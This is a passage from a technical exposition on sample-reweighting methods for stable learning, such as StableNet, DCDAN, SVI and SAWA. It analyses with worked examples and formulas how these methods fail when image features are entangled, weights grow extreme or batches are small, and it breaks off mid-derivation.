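Thresholding at zero only makes sense if features can be negative. Moraffah and colleagues describe the representation as the features extracted from the network. In a standard ResNet-50, the last block ends with a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The network then averages the result over all positions in the image. If DCDAN takes its features after this averaging, none of them can be negative.

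The simpler rule then gives every feature of every image an indicator of 1, even where the feature is zero because it is absent from the image. There are no untreated images, so the second fraction in the balancing loss becomes 0/0. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator, a common way to avoid this error, makes the untreated average zero, and $G$ then measures only how large the weighted features are. Giving more weight to images with weak features would reduce $G$, but that has nothing to do with confounding. The straight-through gradient does not help either, because no update can push a rectified feature below zero.

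The random rule still produces two groups, but one of them mixes grass and sand. Suppose the grass feature is 1 for photographs on grass and 0 for those on sand. All 500 photographs on grass count as treated, and so do about 250 of those on sand. Cows make up 63% of this group and 10% of the remaining 250 photographs, so the difference is 0.53 instead of 0.8. The correct weights of 0.556 and 5 would still remove the difference on average, but the groups change with every random draw, which makes the gradient noisy.

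A better threshold would be each feature's average or median. Another option is to add a linear layer without a rectifier and use its outputs as the representation. Either change would give DCDAN real treated and untreated groups.

Forcing the network to produce nearly binary features has its own drawbacks. CNBB, a baseline from the paper that introduced NICO, limits features to values between −1 and 1 and adds a loss that pushes them toward either end. Its designers built it for AlexNet, an older image network. Zhang and colleagues tried it with a ResNet and report that the extra loss did significant harm and that they struggled to find settings that worked.

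### Why the loss should not choose the weights

DGBR and DCDAN minimise the weighted classification loss over the weights as well as over the network. The derivative of that loss with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\frac1n\sum_k w_kJ_k=\frac{J_i}{n}.$$

The gradient on a sample's weight is that sample's loss times $1/n$. If the network gives one image's correct label a probability of 0.1 and another's 0.9, their losses are $-\ln 0.1=2.30$ and $-\ln 0.9=0.105$. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first image's weight 22 times as fast as the second's. If the sum of the weights must stay constant, the first weight falls and the second rises.

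This is harmful when the network has already learned the shortcut. Suppose it gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for every photograph on grass and 0.1 for every photograph on sand. Leaving aside the wrong labels, the loss is 0.105 for each of the 900 common photographs and 2.30 for each of the 100 cows on sand and camels on grass, with an average of 0.325. If the sum of the weights is fixed, a step of size 0.1 on these losses lowers each rare weight by 0.198 and raises each common one by 0.022. Six such steps would bring the rare weights from 1 to zero, although they would have to rise to 5 for balance.

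The balancing loss pulls in the opposite direction, so the result depends on its coefficient $\lambda$. Let $r$ be the weight of a rare photograph, and let all the weights average 1. The correlation between shape and background is then $1-0.2r$, and the objective is

$$0.105+0.22\,r+2\lambda\,(1-0.2r)^2.$$

The table gives the weights that minimise it while the network still relies on the background.

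| $\lambda$ | Weight of rare photographs | Weight of common photographs | Correlation of shape and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.11 | 1 |

Without weights, the correlation is 0.8. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.34, the learned weights make it stronger. In its next update, the network trains on data in which the background is an even better predictor, which increases the loss on the rare photographs and lowers their weights further.

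These values of $\lambda$ apply only to this example. In DCDAN's printed objective, the loss has a far smaller coefficient because of the extra division by $n$, so its pull is weaker. DGBR's objective has no such division. Its upper limit on the balancing loss restricts the damage but does not eliminate it, because the optimiser still changes the weights as far as the limit allows. With a limit of 0.08, the rare photographs in this example would end with a weight of 4 instead of 5.

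If the network relied on shape, cows on sand would have the same low loss as cows on grass, so the loss would not shift weight between them. Only mislabelled photographs would still lose weight. The danger is therefore greatest when the network learns the shortcut first, as networks often do.

The simplest remedy is to leave the classification loss out of the weight update, as in the weight-estimation step that Xu and colleagues analyse. An implementation of DCDAN could do this by updating the weights using only $G$ and the constraints. Freezing the weights after some rounds, as in the variant of DGBR, would not be enough, because the loss would already have influenced them.

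### StableNet's two steps

StableNet uses one objective for the network and another for the weights. Write $f$ for the part of the network that computes the representation and $g$ for the classifier on top of it. Zhang and colleagues alternate between

$$(f,g)\leftarrow\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i w_i\,L\big(g(f(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

and

$$w\leftarrow\arg\min_{w}\sum_{j<k}\big\|\widehat\Sigma_{jk}(w)\big\|^2,\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_iw_i=n.$$

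$L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\widehat\Sigma_{jk}(w)$ is the table of 25 weighted covariances between the random cosines of features $j$ and $k$. The first step updates only the network, and the second updates only the sample weights, which start at 1.

A large loss on an image of a cow on sand therefore doesn't by itself lower the image's weight. The labels still influence the weights indirectly, because they shape the features, but for a given set of features, nothing favors giving different weights to two images with the same values. Training also doesn't push the network to shrink its features, because the dependence measure is not part of the network's loss. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with disentanglement methods, which force the features to be independent and so change what they mean. They report that they could not train a disentangling model based on a variational autoencoder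 to outperform an ordinary ResNet-18 in any of their settings.

Because of this separation, no single quantity has to fall from one round to the next. An update to the network can undo the independence produced by the last weight update, and an update to the weights can raise the classification loss. Zhang and colleagues train for 30 or 60 passes through the data, depending on the data set, and do not prove that the alternating updates converge. At prediction time, StableNet uses the network without the weight step.

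### Weights from one batch at a time

Image networks train on small random batches, which are harder to balance than the whole data set. A batch with 32 cow photographs contains an average of 1.6 cows on sand. In 35% of such batches, either the cows on sand or the camels on grass are missing, so no weights can balance the batch.

The weights also vary from batch to batch even when no combination is missing. In a batch with 15 photographs of each common kind and one of each rare kind, a cow on sand needs a weight of 8. With 14 of each common kind and two of each rare kind, it needs a weight of 4. So the same photograph can count twice as much in one pass through the data as in the next.

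A network's large number of features makes this problem worse. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its final layer, which form 130,816 pairs and, with five cosines for each feature, about 3.3 million covariances. A batch of 128 images has only 128 weights to adjust. Even if the features were independent, chance would produce correlations of around 0.09 between them in such a batch. The weight update would target these correlations too, although they do not exist in the full data set.

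Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by storing features and weights from earlier batches. For each batch, StableNet goes through these steps:

1. The network computes the features of the current images.
2. The program joins them to $k$ groups of stored features, each the size of a batch, and joins the weights in the same way.
3. Several gradient steps reduce the dependence in this enlarged set. They change only the weights of the current images.
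4. One gradient step on the weighted loss of the current images changes the network.
5. The program mixes the current features and weights into each stored group.

With a batch size of $B$, the weight step works on $(k+1)B$ rows instead of the whole data set. StableNet does not store a weight for each image but learns a new one every time the image appears. Because the weights must adapt within a single batch, their learning rate is 3.0, much higher than the network's initial rate of 0.01 or 0.02. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 restrains the weights.

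The fifth step uses the rule

$$Z'_{G}=\alpha Z_G+(1-\alpha)Z_L,\qquad w'_G=\alpha w_G+(1-\alpha)w_L,$$

where $G$ marks a stored group and $L$ the current batch. Each group has its own $\alpha$. A value near 1 gives a long memory, and a small value a short one. (The appendix prints $\alpha Z_G$ in the second formula too, which must be a misprint, because it would add features to weights.)

The rule averages each stored row with an unrelated image, so the resulting rows are not samples from the data. Suppose a stored row describes a cow on sand, with shape 1, background 0 and weight 5, and the corresponding image in the next batch is a camel on sand, with shape 0, background 0 and weight 0.556. With $\alpha=0.5$, the new row has shape 0.5, background 0 and weight 2.78. The product of its shape and weight is 1.39, whereas the average of that product over the two original images is 2.5. Averaging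 features and weights separately therefore loses some of the link between an image and its weight.

A long memory also preserves linear correlations, because all the features of an image are averaged with the same coefficient, but it weakens curved dependence. In the blood-test example with unweighted data and $\alpha=0.9$, the covariance between $S^2$ and $V$, relative to the spread of both variables, falls to 31% of its original size once the store has filled. StableNet introduced random cosines to detect this kind of dependence, so it also needs the current batch and some short-memory groups.

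Zhang and colleagues tested the store on NICO. Without it, the results varied noticeably between runs. Enlarging it raised accuracy slightly and reduced the variation significantly.

They also varied the number of random cosines, and the version without any did worse. Measuring dependence on only a random subset of the features saves time. Using 30% of ResNet-18's features leaves about 11,800 pairs, or 9% of the total. These comparisons cover one data set and one type of network.

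For a data set of moderate size, a simpler alternative to the store is to compute the features of every image after each pass through the data and learn one lasting weight per image. This is practical because the 512 features of 10,000 images take up about 20 megabytes. The features become slightly outdated during the next pass, but every row describes a real image and every rare combination in the data is available. Zhang and colleagues rejected weights for the whole data set because they require too much storage and computation, but this matters mainly for much larger data sets.

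### The printed covariance and the released code

The weighted covariance printed for StableNet, as discussed earlier, uses each weight twice. For two features with average weight 1, it is essentially

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2SV]-\mathbb{E}[wS]\,\mathbb{E}[wV],$$

whereas the ordinary formula has $w$ instead of $w^2$ in the first term. The earlier solution, with weights of about 0.75 and 3.3, was for features coded as 0 and 1. If they are coded as −1 and 1 instead, both weighted averages are zero by symmetry, and with $a$ for the common weight and $b$ for the rare one, the formula becomes

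$$0.9a^2-0.1b^2,$$

which is zero when $b=3a$. Since the weights average 1, this gives $a=0.833$ and $b=2.5$. The correlation that remains is $0.9\times0.833-0.1\times2.5=0.5$, compared with 0.8 before weighting. In the weighted data, 70% of the photographs on grass are still labelled "cow", against 30% of those on sand.

Adding a constant to a feature, such as one coded as 0 and 1, does not change a proper covariance. The random cosines make the problem with the printed formula worse, because each has a different average, so the 25 covariances for a pair of features require different weights. For features coded as −1 and 1, the expected sum of the squared covariances over the random draws is smallest at weights of about 0.86 and 2.3, which leave a correlation of 0.54. An optimiser that minimised the printed formula perfectly would therefore remove only about a third of the correlation in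 this example.

In the notes to the official *StableNet* code, Zhang and colleagues warn that three settings need careful tuning: `lrbl`, `epochb` and `lambdap`. Judging by their names and the published algorithm, these are the learning rate of the sample weights, the number of weight updates per batch and the strength of a penalty. The researchers add that the best values can vary with the task, the hardware and even the random seed, and that applying the code directly to a new problem may give different results from theirs. Such tuning is difficult for someone who has no target images, because they cannot measure which setting works best on those images.

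To check which covariance a program computes, one can run it on the four kinds of photograph in their original proportions, with weights of 0.556 and 5 and without random cosines. The ordinary formula gives zero. The printed formula gives about −0.11 if the features are 0 and 1, and about −2.2 if they are −1 and 1.

### Choosing a procedure

The last column of the table combines the parts of the three methods that avoid the problems above. It keeps StableNet's separate steps, corrects the covariance and, when the data set is small enough, replaces the blended store with features of real images. No published experiment has tested this exact combination.

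| Choice | DGBR | DCDAN | StableNet | Suggested start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | original inputs as treatments, encoder output balanced | ResNet-50 features, binarised | output of $f$, before the classifier | last layer before the classifier, standardised |
| Dependence measure | balancing loss | balancing loss | covariances of random cosines, each weight used twice | covariances of random cosines, each weight used once |
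| Update schedule | regression, weights, autoencoder, with a shared loss | network, weights, with a shared loss | weights on dependence only, then network on weighted loss | as in StableNet |
| Memory | one weight per sample | one weight per sample | $k$ blended groups from earlier batches | all features, recomputed after each pass; blended groups for very large data sets |
| Weight penalty | limits on the squares and on the sum | limits on the squares and on the sum | exact sum, penalty coefficient 0.3 | exact sum, penalty on the squares, regular check of the effective sample size |

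## When one learned feature mixes stable and shortcut information

All the methods in the last section reduce dependence between the coordinates of the representation, which are the separate numbers the network computes from an image. This removes a shortcut only if some coordinates describe the animal and others describe the background. The theorems for given variables assume this separation, but ordinary training does not guarantee it, and a single coordinate can carry both kinds of information.

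### Independent features that hide a shortcut

Let $S$ measure an animal's shape and $V$ its background, both on continuous scales with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Suppose the network computes the features $Z_1=S+V$ and $Z_2=S-V$. Their covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S+V,\,S-V)=\operatorname{Var}(S)-\operatorname{Var}(V)=0.$$

If $S$ and $V$ are jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated features are also independent. With equal weights, the squared covariances, HSIC and the random cosines are then all zero, and SRDO's classifier can do no better than chance at separating real rows from shuffled ones. Equal weights also have the smallest possible sum of squares, so they minimise the penalty too. An optimiser that starts from equal weights stays there, and the correlation between shape and background remains 0.8.

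The theorems still hold here, but they exclude neither feature. If the label is $S$ plus noise, predicting it requires both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, because $S=(Z_1+Z_2)/2$. Both features therefore belong to the minimal stable variable set, so neither gets a coefficient of zero.

With unlimited data, least squares gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5 and recovers $S$ exactly. The trouble starts when training shrinks the coefficients, as most networks do through weight decay. A penalty of 0.4 on the squared coefficients gives

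$$\hat\beta_1=\frac{1.8}{3.6+0.4}=0.45,\qquad \hat\beta_2=\frac{0.2}{0.4+0.4}=0.25,$$

so the prediction is $0.70\,S+0.20\,V$. If the features had been $S$ and $V$ themselves, and weights had made them independent, the same penalty would have given $0.71\,S$ and nothing for $V$. A network that drops $Z_2$ because it varies so little does worse. Its prediction is $0.5(S+V)$, and its mean squared error from using the background is 0.1 in the source domain but 0.9 where the correlation is −0.8.

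Without the Gaussian assumption, the weights can even move in the wrong direction. Code shape and background in the 1,000 cow photographs as −1 and 1. In the 900 photographs where they match, $Z_1$ is 2 or −2 and $Z_2$ is 0, and in the other 100 it is the reverse. Let $a$ be the weighted share of matching photographs, with cows and camels equally common in both groups. For any functions $u$ and $v$,

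$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(u(Z_1),v(Z_2)\big)=-a(1-a)\,\big(\bar u-u(0)\big)\big(\bar v-v(0)\big),$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the averages of each function at 2 and −2. Plain covariance is zero for every $a$. HSIC is proportional to $a^2(1-a)^2$, which is largest at $a=0.5$, the point where shape and background are independent. Starting from $a=0.9$, gradient descent therefore moves towards $a=1$ and discards the cows on sand and the camels on grass. The effective sample size would still be a healthy-looking 900.

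SRDO goes wrong in the same way. With an accurate classifier, it weights the matching photographs 1.10 and the others 0.12, but the correct weights are 0.556 and 5. These weights raise the share of grass photographs labelled "cow" from 82% to 89%. All four combinations of shape and background occur in these data, but $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are never both nonzero, so the features lack overlap even though the factors have it. Noise in real features would weaken this effect.

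### Changing the features instead of the weights

When the balancing loss also trains the network, as in the DCDAN method of Moraffah and colleagues, the network can lower the loss by mixing stable and shortcut information in its features. With the Gaussian $S$ and $V$ as features and thresholds at zero, the images with $S\ge0$ and those with $S<0$ differ by 1.28 in their average $V$, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The balancing loss is then $2\times1.28^2$, about 3.26. If the network changes its features to $S+V$ and $S-V$, the loss falls to zero with equal weights. The final layer can undo the change, so every prediction stays the same. Standardising the features prevents the network from shrinking them, but it doesn't prevent this mixing.

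StableNet does not reward such a change, because it keeps the dependence measure out of the network's loss. The classification loss doesn't reward separation either, because it is the same for both pairs of features. DGBR is better protected when its inputs are meaningful variables, since the encoder cannot redefine its treatments. Image pixels have no such fixed meaning, because the same pixel may show part of a cow in one photograph and grass in the next.

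A network can also balance its features by discarding information. Assaad, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Representation Learning with Balancing Weights*, warn that enforcing balance too strongly can erase a moderately predictive feature because it is distributed very unevenly between the groups. They compute the weights from the original variables before learning any representation. If these weights balance the original variables perfectly, they also balance every feature computed from them. That works for patient records with a few dozen entries, but balancing all the pixels of a photograph isn't feasible.

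### One factor in many coordinates

A network may also store the same stable factor in several coordinates. Suppose four binary coordinates each indicate the animal's shape, and each is wrong in 5% of photographs, independently of the others. Weights that make all four mutually independent reduce 1,000 photographs to an effective size of about 84. The 13 or 14 photographs in which two coordinates indicate a cow and two a camel would carry 37.5% of the total weight. With only two such coordinates, the effective size would be about 344. This reweighting does not weaken the shortcut, because the background still matches the animal in 90% of the weighted data.

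Yu and colleagues alternate between weighting and feature selection to address this problem. Selection gives each feature $i$ a probability $\mu_i$ of being stable, and the next round of weighting multiplies the covariance of features $i$ and $j$ by $1-\mu_i\mu_j$ before squaring it. If both probabilities are 0.9, the penalty for that pair falls to about 4% of its original value, so the method does little to separate copies of the same factor. It fails on mixed coordinates, however, because selection can only keep or drop a whole coordinate, and predicting the label from $S+V$ and $S-V$ requires both.

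### What the identifiability results prove

A representation is called disentangled if each underlying factor has its own coordinate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled inputs alone. For any two or more independent factors $z$ with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and each coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor nearly everywhere. If the factors are standard Gaussian, $f$ can be a rotation. The inputs have the same distribution whether $z$ or $f(z)$ generated them, so a method that separates one set of factors must mix the other.

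The proof assumes that the factors are independent. Shape and background are not independent in the source domain, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. The assumption fits the weighted distribution, where independence is the goal. Even if perfect weights made shape and background independent, infinitely many mixed representations would also have independent coordinates. This limit applies to StableNet's weight step, because it receives features without labels, and also to DCDAN's balancing loss. The theorem does not cover either method as a whole, because labels also train their networks. It also does not apply to DWR or SRDO when someone supplies meaningful variables, because these methods then have no representation to learn.

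Labels alone do not determine which information is stable and which is a shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to generate the same data, which consist of two binary features and a binary label.

- In one, $X_1$ is a coin flip, the label copies it 75% of the time, and $X_2$ copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
- In the other, $X_2$ is the coin flip, the label copies it 85% of the time, and $X_1$ copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another.

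When the data are pooled in equal parts, the two cases give the same probabilities. Both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only $X_1$ in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. The stable feature is $X_1$ in one case and $X_2$ in the other, and no method can tell from the pooled data which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove that, for pooled data in general, there is another case with the same probabilities but a different stable feature, if "stable" means a direct cause of the label.

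This does not contradict the earlier result that the minimal stable variable set is unique when the data have overlap, because the premises differ. Stable learning assumes that the shortcut adds no information about the label once the stable features are known. Here the shortcut is an effect of the label and does add information, so the minimal set contains both features, and the probability of the label given both changes between environments.

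This result therefore applies to all five weighting methods when they are used without that assumption. In the example, weights of 0.74 for cases where the features agree and 1.54 for the rest make $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent. In the weighted data, $X_1$ matches the label 65% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time. The weights are the same for both processes, so the shortcut remains the better predictor in the first process.

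Lin and colleagues confirmed the problem with coloured handwritten digits. They tested EIIL, a method that infers environments from the errors of an ordinarily trained model. In a test domain where the shortcut's link to the label was reversed, EIIL's accuracy was 67.2% when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

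One of their corollaries also rules out "independent weights" for each sample, but it does not apply to StableNet. The corollary concerns a method that uses weights to assign samples to environments and chooses them to make features look unstable. With a separate weight for each sample, that method can put every image whose shape matches its label in one environment and the rest in another, which makes even shape look unstable. StableNet, like other stable learning methods, instead chooses its weights to reduce dependence between features.

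Lin and colleagues' remedy uses side information, such as the time or place of a photograph. This information must provide no further information about the label once the stable features are known, and it must reveal a change in every shortcut. Their guarantees cover selecting from given features and using linear feature extractors, but not general networks.

### Bias from what the representation leaves out

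A representation can also lose information that the weights need. Clivio, Feller and Holmes (2024), in *Towards Representation Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference*, split the error of a weighted average into parts. For weights computed from a representation $\phi(X)$, two parts can remain. One is the imbalance left in the representation. The other, which they call confounding bias, is

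$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid\phi(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid X]\big],$$

where $P$ is the group to be weighted and $Q$ the group it should match. No weights computed from $\phi$ can remove this part. It is zero if $\phi$ keeps everything that determines the average outcome, or everything that determines the correct weights.

Suppose the network in the cow example recognises the background perfectly but gets the shape wrong in one photograph out of ten, whatever the background. Among the 500 photographs on grass, its shape feature indicates "cow" in 82%, and 89% of those are labelled "cow". Half of the remaining 18% are also labelled "cow". Weights that balance this feature perfectly give these two groups equal total weight, so the weighted share labelled "cow" is about 70% on grass and, by symmetry, 30% on sand. The correct share is 50% on both. More than half of the original 32-point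 excess therefore remains, even though the shape feature is 90% accurate and the dependence measure is zero.

Clivio and colleagues bound this bias using the typical difference between the correct weights and the best weights that $\phi$ allows, which doesn't require the outcomes. The bound can be far too cautious. In this example it is 0.89, while the true bias is 0.195. Their method learns a representation that keeps the difference between the weights small. On a benchmark of news articles with 3,477 variables, it reduced the error of one weighting method from 0.397 to 0.128. On a benchmark with 25 variables, the error of the same weighting method was about the same with the original variables (0.078) as with the representation (0.079). Compressing the data before weighting can help when there are thousands of variables, provided the representation keeps the relevant information.

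*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) studies the same problem for the effect of a treatment on particular kinds of patient. The bias appears when a representation has too few dimensions, or when too much pressure for balance removes information about confounders, and more data does not remove it. An invertible representation avoids the bias because it keeps all the information, but only two of the 19 methods in the paper's overview include a term that encourages invertibility. An invertible representation can still mix information within each feature. For example, the features $S+V$ and $S-V$ each mix $S$ and $V$, even though both can be recovered from the pair.

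### How far the replies go

Defenders of weighting can answer that real networks are not arbitrary. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concedes that the impossibility theorem ignores the structure of real data, and that this structure may lead some models to the separated solution. Pretraining on a large and varied image collection exposes a network to many animals on many backgrounds, so its features may already be partly separated. Zhang and colleagues used such pretraining for the PACS and VLCS data sets. For NICO, they started from random parameters and still improved on an ordinary network, so pretraining cannot explain all of StableNet's success.

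Partial separation does help, up to a point. Let $Z_1=S+\varepsilon V$ and $Z_2=V+\varepsilon S$, so that each feature contains a little of the other factor. If weights make the two features independent while keeping their variances, the correlation between shape and background becomes

$$-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is −0.20, a large improvement on 0.8. For $\varepsilon=0.2$ it is −0.38. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ it is −0.8, so the weights reverse the shortcut without weakening it.

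Another reply is that separation was never the goal. Zhang and colleagues describe disentanglement as only a way to learn the true relation between relevant features and labels, and reducing dependence can be enough for that. Yu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the lasso (a regression that sets small coefficients to zero) selects the right variables if their correlations with the shortcut are only moderate. If two uncorrelated stable features both raise the outcome, a correlation of 0.6 between each of them and the shortcut is too strong, but 0.4 is acceptable. But this theorem again concerns variables that are given rather than learned. When features are mixed, reducing the dependence between coordinates need not reduce the dependence between the factors, as the cow photographs showed.

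Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods designed to separate factors without labels. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-separated models without the true factors. The models were autoencoders rather than classifiers, so the study provides little evidence about how badly a ResNet mixes its features. In *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2025) assume that deep features are too entangled for decorrelation to work. They choose weights that give each class the same average features and covariances. Their measure of the difference does not change when the features are rotated, so it doesn't matter which coordinate holds which factor. But this balancing would also remove stable information, so they first train a network whose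 features mostly reflect the shortcut.

### Tests for mixing

With background labels for a few hundred images, a researcher can test how well each individual coordinate predicts the background. Each shape must appear equally often on every background in the test images, because shape and background are correlated in the source data, where even a pure shape feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the background. On balanced images, that correlation falls to zero, while $S+V$ and $S-V$ each have a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with both shape and background.

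Locatello and colleagues compare several scores that summarise such tests. The mutual information gap measures how much more information the best coordinate gives about a factor than the second best does. A small gap can mean either that the factor is mixed with others or that several coordinates each encode it alone. Modularity measures whether each coordinate depends on only one factor, so it distinguishes the two cases. A simpler check is to delete the coordinates that best predict the background and retrain the final layer on the balanced images. If the network then recognises shapes much less well, those coordinates carried information about both shape and background.

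When every coordinate of the feature vector depends on shape, but the background is easy to predict from the whole vector, a new final layer may still separate the two. This is why retraining the last layer on balanced data can work when sample weighting fails.

If the background wasn't recorded, one can still test the weights by rotating the standardised features at random, adjusting the final layer to undo the rotation, and learning the weights again. The first two steps leave the network's predictions unchanged, so if the weights change a lot, they depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Stable weights are weaker evidence, because Gaussian features like those in the first example give equal weights after every rotation.

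## When weights become extreme or the network ignores them

Even if each coordinate of the representation describes either the animal or the background, and the weights make the coordinates independent, the trained network can still go wrong. If the shortcut is strong, a handful of rare photographs carry half of the total weight, and the classifier depends on incidental details of those few images. If the network is large enough to fit every training photograph, it may reach almost the same classifier whatever the weights are. Extreme weights are easy to spot by inspecting them, but finding out that the weights had little effect requires checking the network's errors on rare samples.

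### How much data remains after weighting

The average of $n$ independent values with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. A weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2/(\sum_i w_i)^2$, so its effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Let $q$ be the share of the cow and camel photographs in which shape and background agree. Full balance requires a weight of $1/(2q)$ for these photographs and $1/(2(1-q))$ for the rest, which gives

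$$n_{\text{eff}}=4nq(1-q).$$

With 1,000 photographs, this is 360 when 90% agree, about 40 when 99% agree and 4 when 99.9% agree. At 99%, the collection has only five cows on sand and five camels on grass, each with a weight of 50. The weighted share of grass photographs labelled "cow" is 45% if all five camels on grass are labelled correctly, but 55% if one is mislabelled, so a single mistake makes grass appear to count for a cow instead of against it.

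The penalty on squared weights trades some of the balance for a larger effective sample size. The table shows the options at 99% agreement.

| Weight of a rare photograph | Effective sample size | Correlation of shape and background | Grass photographs labelled "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 89% |
| 10 | 550 | 0.80 | 82% |
| 25 | 147 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 50% |

The effective sample size drops by nearly half before the correlation falls to 0.80, the starting value in the original example. No setting of the penalty gives both a weak shortcut and several hundred effective samples, which would require more photographs of cows on sand.

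### Removing less dependence

Part of the loss in effective sample size is avoidable because it comes from removing harmless dependence between stable features. Suppose an animal's muzzle matches its ears in 90% of photographs, and the background independently matches the ears in 90%. Reweighting 1,000 photographs to make all three features independent leaves an effective sample size of 130. Making only the background independent of the other two leaves 360.

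*Differentiated variable decorrelation* (DVD), described in *Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020), uses unlabelled data from several environments to decide which correlations to leave alone. It clusters variables by how stable their correlations are across environments, then learns weights that remove only the correlations between clusters. Ears and muzzles appear together in every country, so they would share a cluster, while grass would be in a different one because it appears with ears more often in some countries than in others. The paper reports better coefficient estimates and more stable predictions on simulated and real data. But DVD needs data from several environments, which basic stable learning does not, and it can detect only the changes that occur in them. If cows stood on grass equally often in every environment, grass could end up in the same cluster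 as ears, and the shortcut would remain.

Yu and colleagues use feature selection instead of extra environments. Their method, Sparse Variable Independence (SVI), trains a new model on the features selected through the rounds of weighting and selection described earlier. In the linear version, the new model is fit by ordinary least squares, so the weights help choose the features but do not reduce the effective sample size for the final fit.

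SVI was tested on simulated data with strongly correlated stable features, using a linear model that left out a product of three of them. The models were trained in one environment and tested in ten, five of which had the shortcut's correlation reversed. With 1,000 samples, the average error was 0.356 for SVI, 0.435 for ordinary least squares and 0.586 for DWR, which removes all pairwise covariances. Even in its worst environment, least squares had a lower error (0.572) than DWR's average. When samples were few, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual sample size. With 2,000 samples, DWR's error was close to that of least squares (0.421 against 0.428), but SVI's was still much lower at 0.357.

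For nonlinear data, Yu and colleagues took weights from SRDO and selected features once, without alternating between the two steps. With 25,000 samples and a strong shortcut, an ordinary small network had an average error of 0.498. Most of the improvement came from selection, which alone reduced the error to 0.208, while SRDO's weights alone reduced it only to 0.469. Using both reduced it to 0.126. In the linear simulation with 1,000 samples, however, selection without weights did worse than least squares (0.498 against 0.435).

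The method also did well on real tabular data. Yu and colleagues trained on house prices from one construction period and tested on five others, and SVI and its one-round version had the lowest errors in four of them. On an income data set, they trained on white women and tested on nine other combinations of race and sex. Every method got worse on men, but SVI's performance dropped the least.

### Averaging several sets of weights

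Starting the optimiser from random weights can also add variation unrelated to the features. Two images of cows on sand with identical features might get weights of 2 and 8 in one run, and 7 and 3 in the next. Averaging the runs gives 4.5 and 5.5, which are closer to the ideal of 5 for both, and increases the effective sample size.

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* turns this into a method called SAWA, which runs the same weighting algorithm from different random starting points and averages the resulting weights. The paper splits the expected squared error of the averaged weights into three parts: the algorithm's bias, which averaging cannot change; the variance of a single run divided by the number of runs; and a term that depends on how similarly the runs err. In the experiments, averaging more than ten runs brought almost no further gain.

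Averaging is safe only if the average of two solutions is itself a solution. The paper proves that this holds for a version of DWR that also fixes the weighted average of each feature, because all the constraints are then linear in the weights. Without that condition, the average may not be a solution. For example, the balanced weights and the unwanted solution described earlier, which almost discards the camels on sand, both make shape and background uncorrelated, but their average leaves a correlation of 0.19.

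The table gives average errors from the paper's linear simulation, in which the stable features had a correlation of 0.9 with each other.

| Method | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples | 15,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| DWR, averaged | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 |
| SVI | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.409 |
| SVI, averaged | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.340 |

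Averaging helped in every column, but DWR still needed 15,000 samples to beat plain least squares. Averaging helped most in a nonlinear test with 25,000 samples and a strong shortcut, where it lowered SRDO's error from 0.469 to 0.201.

SVI did worse than least squares in these tests when the unstable features were also strongly correlated with each other, with 1,000 samples and a stronger shortcut. Its error rose to 0.706, or 0.653 with averaging, compared with 0.602 for least squares and 0.465 for SRDO with averaging. Averaging removes noise from the search for weights but doesn't add rare photographs to the data, so in the 99% example, even perfect averaging leaves an effective sample size of about 40 at full balance.

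### Why weights can stop mattering

Sample weights determine where a model makes errors when it cannot fit all the samples. They have much less effect on a large network, which can fit them all.

Two photographs are enough to show what happens. Put a camel at $x=0$ and a cow at $x=2$ on a single feature, and let the score be $c(x-b)$, with positive scores meaning "cow". The boundary is at $b$ and the slope is $c$. A photograph's margin is its score, counted as positive on the correct side, so the margins are $cb$ for the camel and $c(2-b)$ for the cow. Cross-entropy is close to $e^{-\text{margin}}$ when the margin is large. If the cow has nine times the camel's weight, the same ratio as 5 to 0.556, the loss is about

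$$e^{-cb}+9\,e^{-c(2-b)},$$

and for a given slope it is smallest at

$$b=1-\frac{\ln 9}{2c}\approx1-\frac{1.1}{c}.$$

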